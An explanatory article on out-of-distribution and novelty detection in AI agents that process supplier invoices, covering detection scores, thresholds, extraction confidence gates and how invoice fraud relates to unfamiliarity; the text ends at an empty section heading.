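# Detecting unfamiliar inputs: out-of-distribution and novelty detection in AI invoice processing

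## Invoices, AI agents and what counts as an unfamiliar input

Out-of-distribution detection is a branch of machine learning that deals with inputs unlike those a system learned from or has handled before. Novelty detection means nearly the same thing. The software scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags any whose score passes a limit, so that a person or a stricter check can take over. In accounts payable, the department that pays a company's bills, the inputs are invoices. Several software firms now sell AI agents to process them. These agents are programs that use AI models to carry out multi-step tasks, choosing each step based on what they have found so far.

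### One invoice from a new supplier

Suppose a bakery gets an email with a PDF invoice from a firm called Delmar Racking, for 60 steel racks at $85 each, $5,100 in total. The bakery has never paid Delmar. The invoice goes through six steps: receipt, reading, supplier lookup, matching against the order, approval and payment.

Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent that handles the early steps of invoice processing in Business Central, Microsoft's business management software. The agent monitors a mailbox and creates a separate entry for each PDF. Microsoft advises customers not to give suppliers the mailbox's address, so employees forward the invoices and get the first chance to spot fraud. The agent sends each PDF to a text-recognition service, which extracts the supplier's name, the amounts, the dates and the individual lines. Any PDF that it does not recognise as an invoice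 goes into a list called "unknown document type".

The agent then searches for Delmar in the supplier master file (American software says "vendor master file"), the company's list of approved suppliers. According to the Government of Canada's *Audit of Vendor Management phase I*, such a file holds the names, addresses and bank details that a payment requires. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes a search that starts with an exact match on registration numbers, such as a VAT number, then looks for similar names and addresses, and, if exact matching fails, uses AI to search the supplier list and past transactions. None of these searches finds Delmar, so the agent stops and asks its supervisor, an employee, for help.

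The supervisor can tell the agent to create a record for Delmar. The agent then fills in the record from the invoice, so everything the bakery has on file about Delmar comes from the document it is trying to check. As a safeguard, Microsoft blocks the new record until a person unblocks it. Microsoft notes that companies usually approve a supplier and its bank account by calling the supplier's finance department, which the agent has no tools to do. *Protect your vendor master file from fraudsters* (Washington State Auditor's Office, 2023) goes further and recommends that clerks who pay invoices not be able to add suppliers at all.

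The next check is the three-way match, which confirms that the invoice, purchase order and record of delivery agree. Rockefeller University's *Two-Way and Three-Way Matches* requires this match before payment for goods that pass through the university's receiving department. For the racks, the order should be for 60 at $85 each, the receiving report should show that 60 arrived, and the invoice should total $5,100. Repairs and consulting produce no receiving report, so the university compares only the invoice and the order, which is called a two-way match.

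Whether an agent does the matching depends on the product and even the version. Microsoft's overview lists purchase order matching among the features its agent does not support. But a Microsoft release plan put help with three-way matching into public preview in January 2026, and Dynamics Communities' *Purchase Order Matching with the Business Central Payables Agent* reports that version 27.3 has it. The overview is probably out of date. Ramp, which sells bill-payment software, has an agent that compares each bill with linked purchase orders, contracts and budgets and points out inconsistencies.

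People still make the final approval decision in both products, but agents now handle steps leading up to it. Microsoft's agent produces drafts and never posts an invoice to the accounts by itself. Ramp's software can automatically turn a draft into a bill when its policy checks pass and recent bills from the same supplier show accurate coding. The bill then goes to the usual approvers. Delmar has no recent bills, so its first invoice should not qualify for this automatic step. Ramp's agents also advise the approvers. Ramp says it has issued 90,000 approval recommendations and that customers accepted 90% of them, but that acceptance rate could reflect either good advice or approvers who have stopped checking it.

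Payment no longer needs a clerk either. For eligible invoices, Ramp's software creates a virtual card for the exact amount and enters it in the supplier's payment portal on the due date. In October 2026, the payment companies BILL, Visa and Billtrust launched what they called the first live pilot in which AI agents initiate and complete payments of approved invoices through supplier portals (Bramwell, *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*, 2026).

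Microsoft's agent stops for two kinds of unfamiliar input, documents that may not be invoices and invoices from suppliers it cannot identify. It has no general measure of how unusual an invoice is, and anomaly detection is listed among its unsupported features. Building such a measure would first require a definition of "unusual".

### Novelty, outlier, anomaly

An input is in-distribution when it comes from the same source as the data that counts as familiar, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it does not. Because nobody can inspect the source, in practice OOD means unlike the bakery's past invoices.

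*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines anomalies in terms of probability. The density of normal data at a point x, written p⁺(x), is high where ordinary inputs are common and low where they are rare. An input x is anomalous if p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where the threshold τ is small enough that few normal inputs meet this condition.

Some authors divide the inputs in that low-density region into three kinds, which Ruff and colleagues illustrate with cats. If cats are normal, a dog is an anomaly, because a different process produced it. A LaPerm is an outlier, because it is a rare breed but still a cat. A newly created breed is a novelty, because the population of cats has changed. In the bakery's inbox, a forged invoice from someone who has never sold the bakery anything is an anomaly. A bill for an oven overhaul that happens once in ten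 years is an outlier if it comes from the firm that services the ovens every month. Delmar's invoice, if it is genuine, is a novelty, because the bakery has begun to buy from a new supplier.

The terms "anomaly", "outlier" and "novelty" describe where an input came from, but a detector has only the input itself. Ruff and colleagues note that the methods for finding all three are essentially the same, so they drop the distinction and call everything in the region an anomaly. A real Delmar and an invented one could send the bakery the same PDF, and the detector would give both the same score.

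Authors differ considerably in how they use "novelty" and "out-of-distribution" (OOD). Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reserve "novelty" for surprises within a familiar context and "OOD" for data from an unfamiliar one. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define novelty detection as the search for inputs that fit none of the known categories. They add that people who work on novelty detection do not usually presume that a novel input is erroneous, fraudulent or malicious, and treat it as something to learn from. That attitude matters more here than the definitions, because a company that takes on new suppliers every month would otherwise treat each of them as suspect.

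Outlier detection also differs in procedure. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) explains that it is transductive, meaning that the method has access to all the observations at once. An auditor reviewing last year's payments works this way, but an agent has to deal with Delmar's invoice on the day it arrives and can compare it only with earlier invoices.

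### A new look or a new kind of thing

Suppose the flour mill that has supplied the bakery for years switches to new accounting software. The logo moves, the typeface changes, and the total is now at the top of the page instead of the bottom. The right answer is still that this is an invoice from the mill. Such a change is a covariate shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the distribution of right answers given an input, P(Y|X), stays the same.

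Suppose someone emails a lease contract to the invoice mailbox. If the software has labels only for invoices and credit notes, any label it assigns will be wrong. This is a semantic shift, meaning that the input belongs to a class for which the system has no label. Tamang and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any change in P(Y|X). Their definition would also cover the bakery reclassifying racks from supplies to equipment, so that the same page now needs a different accounting code. Most work on OOD detection uses the narrower definition.

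Yang and colleagues call the detection of covariate shift controversial, because people usually hope that a model will handle inputs that look different by itself. One definition they offer avoids this dispute by saying that OOD detection should catch the inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Under this definition, whether a detector should flag the mill's new layout depends on the task. For high-risk tasks such as classifying medical images, they allow that a model may have to refuse anything that deviates from its training data. With invoices, the software should be able to read a new layout, but the person who approves the payment may still want to know that the layout is new.

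Unfamiliar inputs also differ in how far they are from the familiar data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, call an input near OOD when it resembles the familiar data in some way and far OOD when it is more distinct. Gu, Ming and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Document Out-of-Distribution Detection*, assembled both kinds from documents. They started with a standard collection of scanned pages in 16 classes and kept 12 as familiar, including invoices. They used the other four (letters, forms, scientific reports and presentations) as unfamiliar documents from the same collection, because existing classifiers did worst on them. For unfamiliar documents from elsewhere, they used shop receipts and scientific posters, whose colours and layouts look quite different.

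A scientific poster in the bakery's mailbox would be far OOD and cause little trouble, because nobody would try to pay it. A monthly account statement is near OOD and much more likely to cause trouble. It has a supplier's name, a date and a total, as an invoice does, and paying it could mean paying for the same flour twice.

### Unfamiliar compared with what?

Delmar's invoice fits neither description cleanly. It is an ordinary document, and "invoice" is the right label for it. But the lookup step has to match it to a supplier in the master file, and Delmar is not listed there. The same PDF is therefore in-distribution for the part of the system that recognises documents and a semantic shift for the part that recognises suppliers.

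The lookup's task is called open set recognition. Yang and colleagues define it as sorting inputs from known classes correctly while also detecting inputs from unknown classes. In their example of a benchmark, a system trains on images of six of the ten handwritten digits and is then tested on whether it detects the other four as unfamiliar. The bakery's problem is much more open, because its unknown classes are all the firms that might one day send it a bill, including firms not yet founded, and bills from new firms are a normal part of its business.

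An input is unfamiliar only in comparison with a reference set, the past inputs that someone has chosen to count as familiar. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) makes this point about large AI models, which learn in stages. A model learns first from an enormous general collection of data (pretraining) and later from smaller, more specific ones, so an input can be OOD for one stage and familiar to another. The paper also classifies these collections by how much of them anyone can see. A distribution is fully observable when a representative sample is available, partially observable when there are only summary statistics or an unrepresentative part, and unobservable when there is no sample. The pretraining data of proprietary language models is often only partially observable or unobservable.

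This means that the reference set for an agent built on a language model cannot be everything the model has read. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) gives the size of the training data as one reason why OOD detection for such models has had little research: it is hard to say what the data does not contain. Gu and colleagues met the same obstacle with document models and defined OOD against the dataset for the task at hand. Even a list of the pretraining data would not help the bakery much, because a model might have read a hundred web pages about Delmar Racking, and that would not show whether the bakery buys from Delmar.

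That leaves the bakery's own invoice history and supplier master file, which do not always agree. A supplier can be on file without ever having sent an invoice, so its name is familiar but its invoice layout is not. A supplier can also be in the invoice history but no longer active in the master file. The Washington State Auditor's Office recommends cleaning up the file at least once a year and archiving unused suppliers, and a supplier archived in January may send an invoice in March.

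Each of these involves further choices. The history could cover one year or ten, and one branch or the whole company. It will also contain mistakes. If somebody paid a fraudulent invoice last spring, the next one from the same sender will look familiar.

### Score, threshold and two kinds of error

Once the bakery has a reference set, a detector can use one of many formulas to compute a novelty score, a number for how unlike the reference set an input is. Here, a higher score means a less familiar input, though some papers use the reverse (in Gu and colleagues' notation, a high score means familiar). The threshold is the score above which the system flags an input. Ten invented emails to the bakery's mailbox show what can go wrong.

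| Document | Truth | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| Flour mill, monthly invoice | familiar | 0.05 |
| Electricity bill | familiar | 0.10 |
| Dairy, weekly invoice | familiar | 0.15 |
| Packaging supplier | familiar | 0.20 |
| Van hire | familiar | 0.30 |
| New cleaning firm, common invoice template | unfamiliar | 0.40 |
| Egg farm, faint scan | familiar | 0.45 |
| Oven firm, ten-year overhaul | familiar | 0.70 |
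| Delmar Racking, first invoice | unfamiliar | 0.80 |
| Lease contract, sent by mistake | unfamiliar | 0.90 |

With the threshold at 0.60, the system flags the overhaul, Delmar and the lease. The overhaul is a familiar input, so flagging it is a false alarm. The system also misses an unfamiliar input, the cleaning firm. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches the cleaning firm but adds a second false alarm, the egg farm. Raising it to 0.75 eliminates the false alarms but still misses the cleaning firm. No threshold classifies all ten inputs correctly, because the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

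Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs flagged against the share of familiar inputs flagged as the threshold changes. The area under it is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. The table has three unfamiliar documents and seven familiar ones, which makes 21 pairs. Delmar and the lease each score higher than all seven familiar documents, and the cleaning firm scores higher than five, so the unfamiliar document scores higher in 19 of the 21 pairs. The AUROC is therefore 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

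A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 may still miss many unfamiliar inputs. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested a well-known detector called ODIN on a model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. One test used pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, and ODIN's AUROC was 0.90, the same as the bakery's. With the threshold set to flag 5% of the familiar photographs, ODIN missed 51% of the house numbers but only 4% of the images in another unfamiliar collection. A working system runs at a single threshold, but AUROC averages over every possible one, including many that no company would use.

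Papers on detecting unfamiliar inputs differ on which inputs they call "positive". When Yang and colleagues describe how researchers test anomaly detectors, they count normal inputs as positive, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the detector missed. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks for medical images, treats OOD samples as positive, so a false positive is a false alarm. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found papers using each convention and some that don't state which they use. As a result, the "false positive rate" in two papers can refer to different quantities.

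A single paper can mix the two conventions. *OpenMIBOOD* reports the false positive rate at the point where the detector recognizes 95% of familiar images as familiar. If OOD were the positive class, that rate would always be 5%, so the reported figure must be the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepted as familiar. The AUROC is the same under either convention, but error rates are not. The simplest remedy is to avoid the word "positive" and refer only to false alarms and misses.

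## Unfamiliar, uncertain, misread and fraudulent: four properties that come apart

A novelty flag shows only that an invoice is unfamiliar. The person approving the payment needs to know whether the software read the page correctly and whether the bakery owes the money.

Four properties of an invoice are easy to confuse. An invoice is unfamiliar if it is unlike the reference set. It is uncertain if the software has low field confidence, which is its estimate of how likely it is to have read an item, such as the total, correctly. It is misread if a value in the software differs from the value on the page. It is fraudulent if the sender is deliberately trying to get money that the bakery does not owe. Unfamiliarity depends on the bakery's history, uncertainty and misreading depend largely on the software, and fraud depends on the sender's intentions, which do not appear on the page.

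### Five invoices

| Invoice | Unfamiliar? | Uncertain? | Misread? | Fraudulent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delmar Racking's first invoice, genuine | supplier is new | no | no | no |
| Flour mill, redesigned invoice | layout is new | perhaps | perhaps | no |
| Flour mill's usual layout, a fraudster's bank account | only the account is new | no | no | yes |
| Egg farm, blurred scan | no | yes | perhaps | no |
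| Dairy, butter at $4.40 a pound instead of the agreed $4.00 | only the price is new | no | no | yes, if deliberate |

Delmar's invoice is unfamiliar, but not uncertain, misread or fraudulent. The mill's redesigned invoice can also be misread, because software that expects the total at the bottom of the page may pick up a subtotal there.

The invoice with the fraudster's account is a case of supplier impersonation, in which the sender poses as a supplier the company already pays. A detector that compares layouts gives it a low novelty score, while one that compares account numbers with the supplier master file gives it a high score. The mill could have sent the same page honestly if it had changed banks.

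The egg farm's scan scores below the 0.60 threshold, so the system does not flag it. The software may still misread a smudged 3 as an 8.

The dairy's supplier record, layout and account are all familiar, and the software reads its invoice perfectly. Only a comparison with past butter prices would show anything odd. *Explainable Detection of Anomalous Unit Prices in Public Procurement* (2026) tested such comparisons using average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when true cases rank nearer the top. A simple rule that flags prices more than three standard deviations from the norm for the same product class and unit scored 0.51. Three general-purpose outlier detectors working within the same groups scored 0.18 to 0.40, though one of them beat the rule on a different measure when reviewers could check only 4% of the prices. A ranking trained on human verdicts scored 0.81. Price checks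 can therefore detect some overcharges, but they have little to do with whether the document looks familiar.

A misreading can also happen without any of the other three properties. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, describes an AI model that had to extract the issue date from a clearly printed broadcasting document. The model instead returned the print date from the footer, with a stated confidence of 0.995.

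### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) compares two ideal safety monitors for a model. One rejects every input from outside the training distribution. The other rejects every input the model gets wrong. They reject the same inputs only if the model is right on every input from inside that distribution and wrong on every input from outside it.

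To measure the gap, the researchers used the known labels to simulate a perfect novelty detector and counted how many errors by two image classifiers it would catch. In at least half of the 18 tests with images from unknown classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors, and every error it missed was on a familiar image. When the researchers brightened, blurred or pixelated images, it missed a larger share and also rejected many images that the classifiers got right. One brightness change lowered a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%, so rejecting all the altered images would have discarded four correct answers for every wrong one.

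The 7% depends on how the tests mixed familiar and unfamiliar images, so it does not apply to invoices, though the reasoning does. A perfect novelty detector would let the egg farm's smudged 3 through and stop the mill's redesigned invoice even when the software had read it correctly.

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that many OOD detectors make the opposite mistake of treating high uncertainty as if it meant that the input was out-of-distribution. Such a detector might flag the egg farm as an unfamiliar supplier because the farm's dirty scanner produces unclear invoices.

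Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose scoring the input's familiarity and the model's confidence separately, and accepting an output only if each score passes its own threshold. In their tests on images, this made classifiers substantially more reliable when the unfamiliar images were very different from the familiar ones, but helped only marginally when they were similar. Their main measure picks the best pair of thresholds after the fact, so on that measure two scores can never do worse than one. For the bakery, the gain would be smallest on near-OOD documents such as account statements.

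### Two reasons to stop an unfamiliar invoice

The bakery has two separate reasons to stop Delmar's invoice. The software may misread a page unlike those it has handled before, and nobody at the bakery has verified Delmar.

Misreading is less of a worry with better models. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), large models approach human accuracy on clean documents, although public leaderboards measure them on curated, well-aligned scans. Difficult pages still cause errors. In *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested models on registers from villages excluded from the training data. Claude Opus 5.5, given two worked examples, scored 79% and 81% on two reading tasks. A far smaller model trained on about 130,000 such pages scored 95% and 97%. On these pages, training on the document type mattered more than general ability.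 Delmar's printed PDF is much easier, and a current model will probably read it correctly the first time.

Reading the invoice more accurately gives the bakery the exact account number on the page, but it doesn't help verify that the account belongs to Delmar. That information has to come from outside the document, through a source that the sender did not supply. One company told the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2026) that somebody posing as a client had emailed new bank details. Its staff confirmed them by calling the number in the email. The company later wired money to the fraudster and got it back only because the account could not accept wires.

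A flag for possible misreading calls for a second look at the page, while a flag for an unverified sender calls for a check through contact details the sender did not supply. If a company switches off its novelty flags because a new model reads everything well, it would also lose the check on unverified senders.

### Estimating whether a field is right

A language model writes each value in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each. The average of the logarithms of these probabilities is a poor measure of field confidence, because a model can copy garbled text with high probability at every step.

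Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, tested an alternative called ExtractConf on DocILE, a public collection of real business invoices with labels for 55 kinds of field. GPT-4o processes each invoice twice, using different prompts. One prompt lists the fields by name, which pushes the model to fill every slot, so it tends to invent values for missing fields. The other tells the model to list the values it finds in the document, so it tends to overlook inconspicuous ones. Because the two readings fail in different ways, a disagreement between them signals a possible error.

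ExtractConf combines this with other evidence, including how confidently a separate text-recognition program read the same spot, how sharp the image is there, and how far apart on the page the two readings found the value. A classifier built from decision trees uses 40 signals in total to estimate the probability that the field is correct.

Kumar trained the classifier on 1,072 fields and tested it on 267. GPT-4o got about 26% of the fields wrong, and none of these errors were planted. The classifier's AUROC for ranking correct fields above wrong ones was 0.928. Average token probability scored 0.705, GPT-4o's stated confidence 0.692, and agreement across five repeated answers 0.744. The text-recognition signals alone reached 0.896, slightly more than the 0.880 from a classifier trained only on token probabilities and related statistics. Kumar concludes that documents cause most of the errors,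 but a difference of 0.016 on 267 fields is weak evidence for that.

In the top confidence band, 99.1% of fields were correct, compared with 73.3% overall. Kumar also gives 99.1% as the accuracy of the most confident 80% of fields, which cannot be right. If 73.3% of all fields are correct, the accuracy of any 80% of them can be at most about 92%.

### Accepting a field only within an error budget

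A confidence score still needs a rule for when to act on it. Jin and colleagues built a selective gate, which accepts fields whose estimated probability of being correct is at least λ and sends the rest to a person. The operator chooses a maximum error rate α, such as 10%. Learn-Then-Test, a statistical procedure, then tries candidate values of λ on a calibration set of labelled fields that the developers hold back for this purpose. It picks a value that should, with a stated probability, keep the error rate among accepted fields at or below α.

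The score uses three kinds of evidence: legibility, layout and validation. Legibility includes whether the model and a text-recognition program agree. For layout, the software divides the page into a 32 × 32 grid, marks the cells that contain text, retrieves the 50 most similar past pages and compares the field's position with its position on those pages. Validation checks whether the date is real, net plus tax equals the total, an account number passes its checksum, and a second AI model returns the same value.

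The number of similar past layouts influenced the score more than any other signal, and the score was lower when there were few. In this design, an unfamiliar layout therefore makes an invoice uncertain even if the model has read every field correctly.

On 500 DocILE invoices, the gate accepted 49.4% of fields with a 10% budget and 28.1% with a 5% budget. A gate using only the models' stated confidence accepted at most 1.6% with the 10% budget. By Jin and colleagues' own labels, the two models they used got only 52% and 54% of these fields right, although they write that modern models have largely solved extraction. Strict marking may explain some of these errors. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, Gurram (2026) reports that people who rechecked a similar automatic marking scheme on shop receipts judged 21% of its supposed errors to be correct.

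A 10% budget can still leave errors on most invoices. If each invoice had ten accepted fields, each with an independent 10% chance of error, only 35% of invoices would be free of errors. In practice, errors cluster because a bad scan spoils several fields at once. This clustering leaves more invoices fully correct, but it also weakens the guarantee. Gurram found that it roughly halves the amount of evidence in a calibration set.

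Gurram also shows how easily a simple gate can exceed its error limit. Using 800 receipts, he fitted a confidence score and its threshold on the same data. The error rate among accepted fields averaged 12.7% against a limit of 10%, and the gate exceeded the limit in 95% of random splits of the receipts. Fitting the score and threshold on separate data lowered the average to 9.6%, with 31.8% of fields accepted, but the gate still exceeded the limit in almost half of the splits. A guarantee that treated whole documents as the unit covered only 6% of fields. However, when people checked 149 fields accepted by one version of the gate, they found just two errors, so the automatic marking had overstated its error rate. Jin and colleagues count errors field by field, so a buyer should ask whether the guarantee allows for clustering within documents.

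Munim and colleagues report on a simpler gate used in government. A page gets a quick check instead of a full review if every token in every field has a probability of at least 0.99 and the page passes every validation rule. In their test, 52.8% of register index pages met the probability condition, and 99.3% of those were entirely correct. But in 5 of the 15 test villages, fewer than 99% of these pages were entirely correct, and no threshold that passed a useful share of pages reached 99% in every village. A new supplier, like a new village, may have its own error rate at the same threshold.

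Field confidence is also less reliable on unfamiliar documents. Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, trained a confidence estimator on DocILE and another collection of business documents. On new pages from the same collections, its AUROC for whether a value was correct was 0.940. On two new collections, it was 0.611 for shareholding notices and 0.783 for foreign-agent registrations. VERDICT also estimates whether it has found the right place on the page. Labelling about 120 fields from each new collection raised the AUROC of that estimate from 0.641 to 0.905 on one and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the other. The weaker confidence scores on unfamiliar documents are a good reason to compute a novelty score even when the main worry is misreading.

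### A forgery that passes both checks

Suppose a fraudster obtains one of the mill's invoices, replaces the account number and sends it to the bakery as a clean PDF. In ExtractConf, both readings give the same number in the same place, the image is sharp, and the text-recognition program's output matches. In the OCBC gate, every field is where it was on many past mill invoices. The account exists, so its number passes the checksum. Net plus tax equals the total. The second AI model returns the same values because it reads the same page. Both systems should give high confidence, and the gate would accept the fields.

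Neither system has made a mistake by its own standard, because a field counts as correct if it matches the text on the page, and this one does. A forgery made from a digital original might even score higher than a real invoice that the mill had printed and scanned. The experiments also provide little direct evidence about the bank account number, the field that matters most here, because it is not among the 19 DocILE field types that Jin and colleagues tested.

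This kind of fraud also gets past people. One respondent told AFP that a scammer had taken over a key supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which staff processed "in the normal way with all approval steps". The scammer asked for a change of bank account at the same time, and somebody entered the change before the treasury department could confirm it.

### From unfamiliar to fraudulent

Few people would say that every unfamiliar invoice is fraudulent. The more reasonable claim is that unfamiliarity is evidence of fraud, and it rests on four premises:

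1. A fraudulent invoice differs from the company's honest invoices in some feature.
2. The detector compares that feature.
3. Honest invoices seldom differ in it.
4. The fraudster cannot easily remove the difference.

If all four hold, an invoice that the detector flags is more likely to be fraudulent than one it does not flag.

**A fraudulent invoice may not differ from a genuine one in any feature.** Most invoices from impersonators do differ, because the fraudster needs the money to reach an account that the real supplier does not control. But there may be no difference when a genuine supplier overcharges or an employee colludes with one. Among organisations that AFP surveyed about fraud in 2025, 70% named fraudulent email as a source, 13% a supplier or other third party, and 3% an insider. In the previous year's survey, 45% of respondents cited supplier impersonation, up 11 percentage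 points, according to Georgia CEO's *Survey* (2025). These figures cover only the fraud that companies noticed, and padded bills from a trusted supplier may be harder to notice than a missing payment. With employee fraud, familiarity can be a warning sign. ASIS's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* cites figures from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners in which an unusually close association with a supplier or customer was a red flag in 17% of cases.

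**The detector compares that feature.** A detector can be good at finding novelty and still find the wrong kind. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, planted five types of anomaly in a company's ledger of about 280,000 entries. Three detectors each averaged 98 anomalies in their top 100 entries, but at least 95.8 of those 98 were of one type, entries in a ledger account that the company had never used before. An auditor who read only those 100 entries would have seen almost nothing of the other four types. A detector that responds mainly to page layout could likewise fill the bakery's review queue with redesigned invoices and miss the mill's new bank account.

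**Honest invoices from known suppliers seldom name a new bank account.** The strength of a flag as evidence of fraud is the ratio P(flag | fraud) / P(flag | honest). Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of fraudulent invoices from apparently known suppliers name an account that is not on file, and 2% of honest ones do. A flag for an unfamiliar account then multiplies the odds of fraud by 45. If 60% of fraudulent invoices and 20% of honest ones have an unfamiliar layout, a flag for layout multiplies the odds by only 3. For new suppliers, an unfamiliar account is useless as evidence, because an honest new supplier's account is always new too. The real rates can't be calculated from AFP's survey, which counts organisations and not invoices. The share of flagged invoices that are fraudulent also depends on how rare fraud is.

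**The fraudster cannot easily remove the difference.** A layout is easy to copy from a single stolen invoice, and a hijacked mailbox provides the right sender address. The bank account is harder to disguise, but a fraudster can first get it changed in the supplier master file, as in the hijacked mailbox case, so that later invoices match the file. Unfamiliarity also fades with repetition. In Jin and colleagues' system, each new layout enters the index and becomes familiar after a few occurrences. They present this as an advantage, but it would apply equally to a fraudster's layout if the first few invoices got through.

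The argument is therefore strongest for a new bank account on an invoice from a known supplier, provided that the bakery compares the account with details it has verified. It is weak for new layouts, and it fails for the dairy's overcharge unless the detector compares prices. Even where a flag is useful evidence of fraud, the lack of one may not be useful evidence that an invoice is genuine. With the invented figures for layout, the lack of a flag only halves the odds that an invoice is fraudulent, which is hardly enough to justify paying it without the other checks.

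## Scoring unfamiliarity from a model's outputs and internal features

Whether a novelty flag helps against fraud depends on which invoice features the detector compares, and that depends on how it computes its score. Most published methods compute the score from the final outputs or intermediate values of a neural network trained for another task, such as sorting documents by type. Researchers introduced the best-known scores between 2016 and 2022, mostly for photographs, and have since argued about whether these scores measure unfamiliarity at all.

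### A classifier with two labels

Suppose the bakery's software sorts pages into invoices and credit notes. A neural network turns each page into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer turns the features into one number per label, called a logit. This network has only two features, while real networks have hundreds or thousands, few with an obvious meaning. Feature a is high for demands for payment and low for refunds, and feature b is the amount of running text. The last layer doesn't use b because the amount of text doesn't help to tell invoices from credit notes. The logits are a/2 for "invoice" and −a/2 for "credit note".

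The reference set has eight pages, each with a position (a, b). The four invoices are at (2, 2), (6, 2), (4, 1) and (4, 3), and the four credit notes are at (−2, 2), (−6, 2), (−4, 1) and (−4, 3). Of four new pages, the dairy's invoice at (5, 2) and the egg farm's faint scan at (1, 2) are familiar. An account statement at (3, 2) and a lease contract at (6, 6) are unfamiliar because the software has no label for either.

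### Scores from the outputs

A function called softmax turns the logits zᵢ into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed using the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability, as a baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs. A high value indicates a familiar input, so the novelty score is 1 − max pᵢ. The egg farm's logits are 0.5 and −0.5, which give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 and a novelty score of 0.27. The lease's logits are 3 and −3, so its novelty score is only 0.002. The classifier is almost certain that the lease is an invoice, because a lease demands payment. ODIN, which missed half the house numbers in the test by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, is a 2017 refinement that rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before computing the score.

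Softmax discards some information. If both logits rise by 10, the probabilities stay the same. The energy score, which Weitang Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps the overall size of the logits:

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Energy is high when every logit is low, meaning that the page fits none of the labels well. In this example, one logit is always the negative of the other, so energy ranks the four pages in the same order as softmax, with the lease as the most familiar.

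### Scores from the features

In 2018 Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed measuring how far an input's features lie from those of each known class. Their method computes the mean μᵢ of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features normally vary around those means. The novelty score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

s(x) = minᵢ (f − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μᵢ)

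Here f is the feature vector of the new page. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar pages vary little. The bakery's invoices have a mean of (4, 2), with a variance of 2 along a and 0.5 along b. The lease deviates by 2 along a and 4 along b, so its score is 2²/2 + 4²/0.5 = 34. The egg farm's score is 3²/2 = 4.5.

The nearest-neighbour score, from a 2022 paper by Yiyou Sun and colleagues, is the distance from f to the k-th closest page in the reference set. The score doesn't depend on an assumed shape for each class, but the company has to store every reference page's features. With k = 1, the lease scores 3.6 and the other three pages each score 1.0.

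A density model estimates p(x), how common inputs like x are, and −log p(x) serves as the novelty score. One simple model puts a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) around each class mean. It uses the same distances as the Mahalanobis score, so it ranks pages in nearly the same order.

| Page | Truth | 1 − max softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | −log density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
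| Dairy, invoice | familiar | 0.007 | −2.51 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Egg farm, faint scan | familiar | 0.269 | −0.81 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| Account statement | unfamiliar | 0.047 | −1.55 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Lease contract | unfamiliar | 0.002 | −3.00 | 34.0 | 3.6 | 19.5 |

All of the feature scores and none of the output scores flag the lease as unfamiliar. No score ranks the account statement above both familiar pages, because neither a nor b distinguishes a statement from an invoice.

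With only four invoices behind it, the invoice mean is a rough estimate. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, worked out how much such a score would move if a company had happened to collect a different reference set. For the plain distance to the nearest class mean, the standard deviation is about

T = σ(u) / √n

where n is the number of reference pages in the class and σ(u) is their spread in the direction of the new page. If the score is s and the threshold is t, the chance that a different reference set would reverse the verdict is roughly Φ(−|s − t| / T), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The egg farm is 3.0 from the invoice mean. With a threshold of 3.5, the chance of a reversal is 24%, and with 16 invoices instead of four it would be 8%. The lease is farther from the threshold and lies in a direction where invoices vary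 little, so its chance is 1.5% even with four. Nine of the 11 common scores that Lee and Kang tested on photographs tended to be highest where the verdict was most stable. A high novelty score is therefore no sign of a shaky verdict.

### Likelihood under a language model

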